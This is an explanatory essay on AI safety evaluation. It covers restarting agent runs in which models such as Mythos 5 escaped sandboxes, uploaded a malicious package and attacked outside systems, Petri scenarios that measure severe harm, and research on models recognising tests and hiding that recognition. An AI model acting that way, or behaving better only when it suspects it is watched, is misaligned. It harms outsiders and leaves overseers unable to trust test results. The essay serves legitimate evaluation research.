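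The percentages fit 48 restarts per row, with 33, 32, 11 and 0 attacks or visits. With that many restarts, the difference between 69% and 67% has a margin of error of about 19 points, so the registration record could still have had a moderate effect. Opus 4.7 also already said that the company was real in 89% of its answers to follow-up questions, which left little room for the record to make it more convinced. The 46-point fall after the notice is much too large to be due to chance.

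Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, responded differently. When it was restarted just before it committed to that plan, it wrote that its target might be real in about 11% of restarts, rising to 88% with extra evidence that the internet was real. It still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of restarts, with or without the evidence. Only a line stating that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of restarts.

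Restarts can also show whether a good outcome was luck. An unreleased research model had stopped its attack when it recognised a real company. When Anthropic restarted it from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had about a 50% chance of stopping within 120 actions. If it kept repeating the same reasoning, it might never have stopped. The researchers don't know which of these is closer to what would have happened.

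They also told this model that it could end a broken task without penalty. In every restart, it then gave up within four turns of losing its original target, which is good evidence for giving agents a way to quit.

### What a restart inherits

An edit can show that a piece of text changed the model's behaviour without showing how long the effect would last. When a reminder of the task's scope was the last thing Mythos 5 had read, it stopped in 90% of restarts. When one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, it stopped in 55%, and when three turns did, it stopped in 40%. The effect of the notice that worked on Opus 4.7 might also have faded.

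The same momentum affects the baseline, because a restarted model's context contains a long record of its own aggressive actions, and it may continue partly because of them. The model may also detect slight flaws in the edits and the made-up replies.

Results are even harder to interpret when a model continues another model's run. Anthropic placed newer models at the points where older ones had gone wrong and sampled one turn. In the Mythos 5 run, Opus 5 declined to proceed every time and Mythos 5.1 declined about 85% of the time, compared with about 23% for Mythos 5. But in the research model's run, Opus 5 almost always went ahead.

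These figures measure how a model reacts to a bad situation that it didn't create. Suppose model A would reach that situation in 1% of its own runs and then proceed half the time, while model B would reach it in 50% of its runs and proceed 10% of the time. In restarts, A looks five times worse than B. In complete runs, A would do harm 0.5% of the time and B 5%.

### New scenarios built from the incidents

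Complete runs need a complete environment, so Anthropic used an internal version of Petri. Petri is an open-source tool in which one language model, the auditor, simulates the users, tools and websites that the model under test interacts with. Anthropic built three scenarios. The first is a capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution lies outside the permitted scope. The second is a set of coding tasks that the model can't finish without probing or breaking its sandbox. The third is a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face.

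In 150 runs of the capture-the-flag scenario, the researchers counted how often a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system.

| | Severe harm in capture the flag | Tried to escape the sandbox | Attacked the simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
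| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |

Mythos 5 was clearly the worst in the capture-the-flag scenario. Anthropic says Mythos 5 did worse than all other production models across the replications, but the company's chart shows that the older Sonnet 4.6 tried to escape more often.

The Hugging Face scenario can detect at least a strong tendency to attack. When the researchers ran a version of Opus 4.8 that they had trained to cheat on tasks, it attacked in 38% of runs. Without this check, a result of zero attacks could have meant that the scenario was incapable of producing one.

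### The confound

In 76% of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it treated the machines as real but reasoned that the people or organisations it met were bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also caused severe harm only when they described the environment as a simulation.

They were right, which makes the rates hard to interpret. Breaking into an imaginary company hurts nobody, so the 82% combines a willingness to do harm with a correct judgement that there was nobody to harm. Since no model did severe harm in a scene it took to be wholly real, the rate has two parts:

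harm rate = share of runs judged fake × harm rate in those runs

Suppose a model judges the scene fake in 60% of test runs and does harm in half of those runs but in no others, so its overall rate of harm is 30%. If it mistook real settings for fake ones 1% of the time, and acted on its judgements as it did in the test, its rate of harm outside the test would be 0.5%. If it made that mistake 60% of the time, the rate would be 30%. Testers can't tell these cases apart using the simulated scenario, because it contains no real setting for the model to mistake.

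The original incident suggests that Mythos 5 could make this mistake very often. In its reasoning, the model described what it found as part of a simulation at 72% of its actions and clearly labelled new evidence as real at only 1%. When the researchers showed the same tool outputs one at a time to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. Mythos 5 could therefore read the evidence correctly, but not in the middle of the task. That the model called the scene fake is not enough reason to dismiss the 82%.

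The absolute rates also call for caution because the auditor actively tries to get the model to misbehave, so the model probably does more harm than it would in a fixed environment. The auditor also writes the simulated humans' messages, which can read as if a language model wrote them and so reveal that the scenario is a test. Anthropic doesn't know how often impossible tasks and unclear permissions occur together in ordinary use, and it is wary of using the scenarios to rank its models precisely.

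### Stated and unstated awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The model may state this awareness in its reasoning or answer, or leave it unstated.

Researchers usually measure stated awareness of being tested by having another language model search the transcripts for remarks such as "this may be a test". This gives a lower bound on awareness, because a model can notice a test without writing that down. To get closer to an upper bound, researchers show the model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. But the question may make the model suspicious, and the model may not answer honestly.

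The two measures can move in opposite directions, so a fall in spontaneous mentions isn't necessarily progress. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI results on two versions of Claude. Opus 4.5 spontaneously mentioned a test in 11.0% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 2.3%. But when AISI asked the models afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%.

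A third approach, which requires access to the model's internals, is to look for signs of recognition in its internal activity. One tool for this is a linear probe, a weighted sum of that activity with weights chosen to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that such probes worked to some extent on all six open models it examined, with an AUROC above 0.7. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen test prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1.

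Anthropic has used a different method, which turns a model's internal activity into written descriptions. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the descriptions showed signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from a software-repair benchmark and 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations.

### Comparing test transcripts with real ones

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. In each of the three commercial families, newer models did better than older ones.

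The experiment also revealed two sources of error. A set of questions that works well on one model can underestimate another's ability by up to 0.08. How genuine the real transcripts looked also depended on which model wrote them, which explained 11.25% of the variation in the scores. Every judge found Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most genuine. A tester who compares one company's test transcripts with another company's real ones is therefore partly measuring writing style. Having the judge rewrite up to the last nine messages of each conversation didn't solve this, so Li and colleagues recommend using real transcripts from the same family as the model under test.

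It also matters what gives a test away. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, distinguish the task from the environment. They collected real coding sessions from AISI staff, summarised the tasks, and had an improved version of Petri re-create them. Claude models then saw a real session and a re-created one and had to pick out the test. Most did worse than guessing, and the best, a preview of Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. The simulated environment was therefore fairly convincing to those models. (All the real sessions came from Sonnet 4.5, so writing style may have affected this result too.)

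The same models could still recognise tests that gave them a chance to sabotage safety research. Their explanations often mentioned the high stakes and the sensitive subject. Better tool replies can't remove that clue, because the task itself is suspicious. Souly and colleagues point out that a model would probably also be suspicious of the same task in real use, so the test could still be representative. That argument works only if such tasks occur in real use, and many of these risks involve jobs that companies probably don't yet give to models.

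### A model trained to signal its awareness

Researchers can't easily check a detector of unstated awareness, because they don't know when the model has recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues tried to create a model that would mark its answers when it had. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that put a section sign (§) in their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. They then trained it to leave both the sign and any talk of testing out of its reasoning.

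Telling the model that the conversation was not an evaluation cut the sign's rate to below 1% on every dataset in that comparison. Without that statement, the sign appeared on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and in 14.8% of ordinary conversations.

The researchers then tried to use the model's internal activity to predict the sign before it appeared. The best linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.66 across four datasets. Two newer methods reached 0.72 and 0.63. None was reliable enough for a tester to determine whether a particular run was affected.

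But the sign is an imperfect measure of awareness. It appeared on only 5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety test, although the original model had voiced suspicions about the purpose of 14% of them. The trained model mostly reacts to exam-like questions and largely misses suspicious intent, which matters more in safety tests. Donnelly and colleagues consider their setting easy because the clues are so conspicuous, so the detectors' failure there is discouraging, but their accuracy at detecting natural awareness remains unknown.

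### From awareness to an invalid result

The argument that awareness makes a test result invalid needs four premises:

1. The model can tell tests from real use.
2. It does so during the test in question, without anyone asking.
3. This changes the behaviour that the test measures.
4. The change is large enough to overturn the conclusion.

The transcript comparisons strongly support the first premise. In some runs, the model says it is being tested, which supports the second premise, but the absence of such statements proves little about the other runs. The third premise has some direct experimental support. Vishwarupe and colleagues recount that OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that a model took more covert actions when they suppressed its reasoning about being in a test, and fewer when they added such reasoning. Researchers have rarely measured the fourth.

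Vishwarupe and colleagues call the quantity in the fourth premise the Evaluation Differential:

ED = rate in test-like settings − rate in settings like real use

In their example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and its developer claims that it will scheme in no more than 10% of real cases. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the real rate is 25% and the claim is false.

Repeating the same test can't reveal whether a model behaves differently when a setting looks like a test. A tester has to use both test-like and real-looking settings and report the results separately, because an average can hide the difference. For example, with equal numbers of runs in each setting, a model that misbehaves in every real-looking run and no test-like run would have the same 50% average as a model that misbehaves in half the runs of each.

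The differential can also be positive, because a model that thinks nothing is at stake may behave worse in a test than it would in deployment. This may have happened in the capture-the-flag scenario, which would make the results too alarming. The more common worry is that a model will behave well because someone is watching, making the results too reassuring. A tester who knows only that a model recognised the test therefore can't tell whether to adjust its score up or down.

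Even if Mythos 5 recognised the test, the 82% is sound evidence that it can take severely harmful actions under those conditions, but weak evidence of how often it would do so elsewhere. Test recognition most weakens claims that a model stays below some limit, particularly for deception, which a model can suppress while it is under observation. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

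### When awareness leaves behaviour unchanged

One reply is that the third premise is false, because a model may recognise a test and still behave as usual, just as a person may in a driving test. Souly and colleagues saw models mention a possible test, then do the task and later reason confidently as if it were real. Similarly, in Mythos 5's restarts, the extra evidence changed what the model wrote about its target but not how often it acted. Donnelly and colleagues list earlier studies on both sides, including one that found at most small effects in open reasoning models.

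This reply shows that a result isn't invalid just because the model recognised the test, but any particular result still could be. A model might answer maths questions the same way whether or not it is being tested, and still hide deception in a test. Experiments that delete a model's statements that it is being tested may also leave it aware of the test. It is also not reassuring that Mythos 5 attacked at the same rate after writing that its target might be real.

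The direct way to check whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is to give it the same task in a test-like setting and a realistic one, and compare the results. For some tests, such as an invented catastrophe, nobody can construct a believable real-world counterpart. In those cases, Vishwarupe and colleagues would treat the difference in behaviour as unknown and make a weaker safety claim.

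### Making the scene more realistic

Testers can also make tests harder to recognise. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried two ways of doing this with Petri in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*.

In critique refinement, the auditor drafts four versions of its next move. A copy of the model under test criticises each one, the auditor revises it twice, and the copy picks the most realistic result. The other method, DISH, runs the model inside a real coding product such as Claude Code, so its instructions and tools match those in real use.

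The researchers measured realism by showing the model a test transcript and a real one and asking which was more realistic. If the model couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the test transcript half the time.

| Model | Ordinary Petri | Critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

On a separate set of coding scenarios, DISH raised Sonnet 4.6's rate from 9% to 21% but didn't reduce stated awareness. Despite these improvements, all the results are far from 50%. When the researchers re-created ordinary coding tasks with either method alone, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 still preferred the real transcript more than 80% of the time. AISI got better results with older models, perhaps because newer ones are harder to fool, though the transcripts also differed.

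Critique refinement also optimises each scene to be rated realistic by the model under test, and the same model then judges the finished transcript. Part of the improvement may therefore be that the model rates scenes as more realistic while still noticing many of the same signs of a test. Ahlqvist and colleagues acknowledge that a model could in principle use its role as critic to influence its own test, though they saw no sign of this.

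Misbehaviour rose for three models and fell for GPT-5.5 in the more realistic scenarios, which were also subtler and more gradual. Sonnet 4.6 went along more often with harm concealed in routine work, while GPT-5.5 no longer met the blatant wrongdoing that had prompted it to take drastic steps such as emailing a regulator. The experiment can't separate the effect of these changes from the effect of lower awareness of the test, so it doesn't show that the three models had been hiding misbehaviour.

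### Replaying real usage

A more radical solution is to start from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took users' ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a different model write the next reply. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of OpenAI's models.

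When asked to identify tests, GPT-5.2 flagged 98.9–100% of transcripts from each group of traditional tests but 5.38% of real conversations. It flagged replayed conversations at no more than 2.6 times the rate for real ones, or at most about 14%.

The gap between 98.9% and 5.38% means that a traditional test could greatly underestimate misbehaviour. A model that behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, and misbehaves in 10% of other conversations, would misbehave in about 0.1% of test runs and 9.5% of real conversations. This is a worst case, because a model may suspect a test less often when nobody asks it to look for one.

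Replay also makes predictions that developers can check after release. It correctly predicted whether misbehaviour would rise or fall 84% of the time for kinds whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Where it could be compared with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, replay was right 92% of the time and the prompts 54%. But for GPT-5.4, its predictions for only 11 of 20 categories were more accurate than assuming no change. Its worst error was for using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, which it predicted would occur in 1.7 per 100,000 conversations. The real figure was 35.2.

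Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the replay software and the real product, which engineers can reduce. Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files and services that may have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had another model imitate the tools, using a copy of the original code, past tool replies and read-only access to network services. With these aids, a GPT-5.4-based judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% without them. A stronger model might notice more.

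Replay would still miss most rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. As in accelerated driving tests, the researchers could oversample the conversations likely to cause failures and reweight the results. But those conversations may look more like tests, which would bring back some of the test awareness that replay avoids.

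Old conversations also can't show how people will use abilities that earlier models lacked. The method tests one reply at a time, whereas the runs in Anthropic's cyber incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours. For such dangers, testers still have to build scenarios and report how often the model recognised them as tests.
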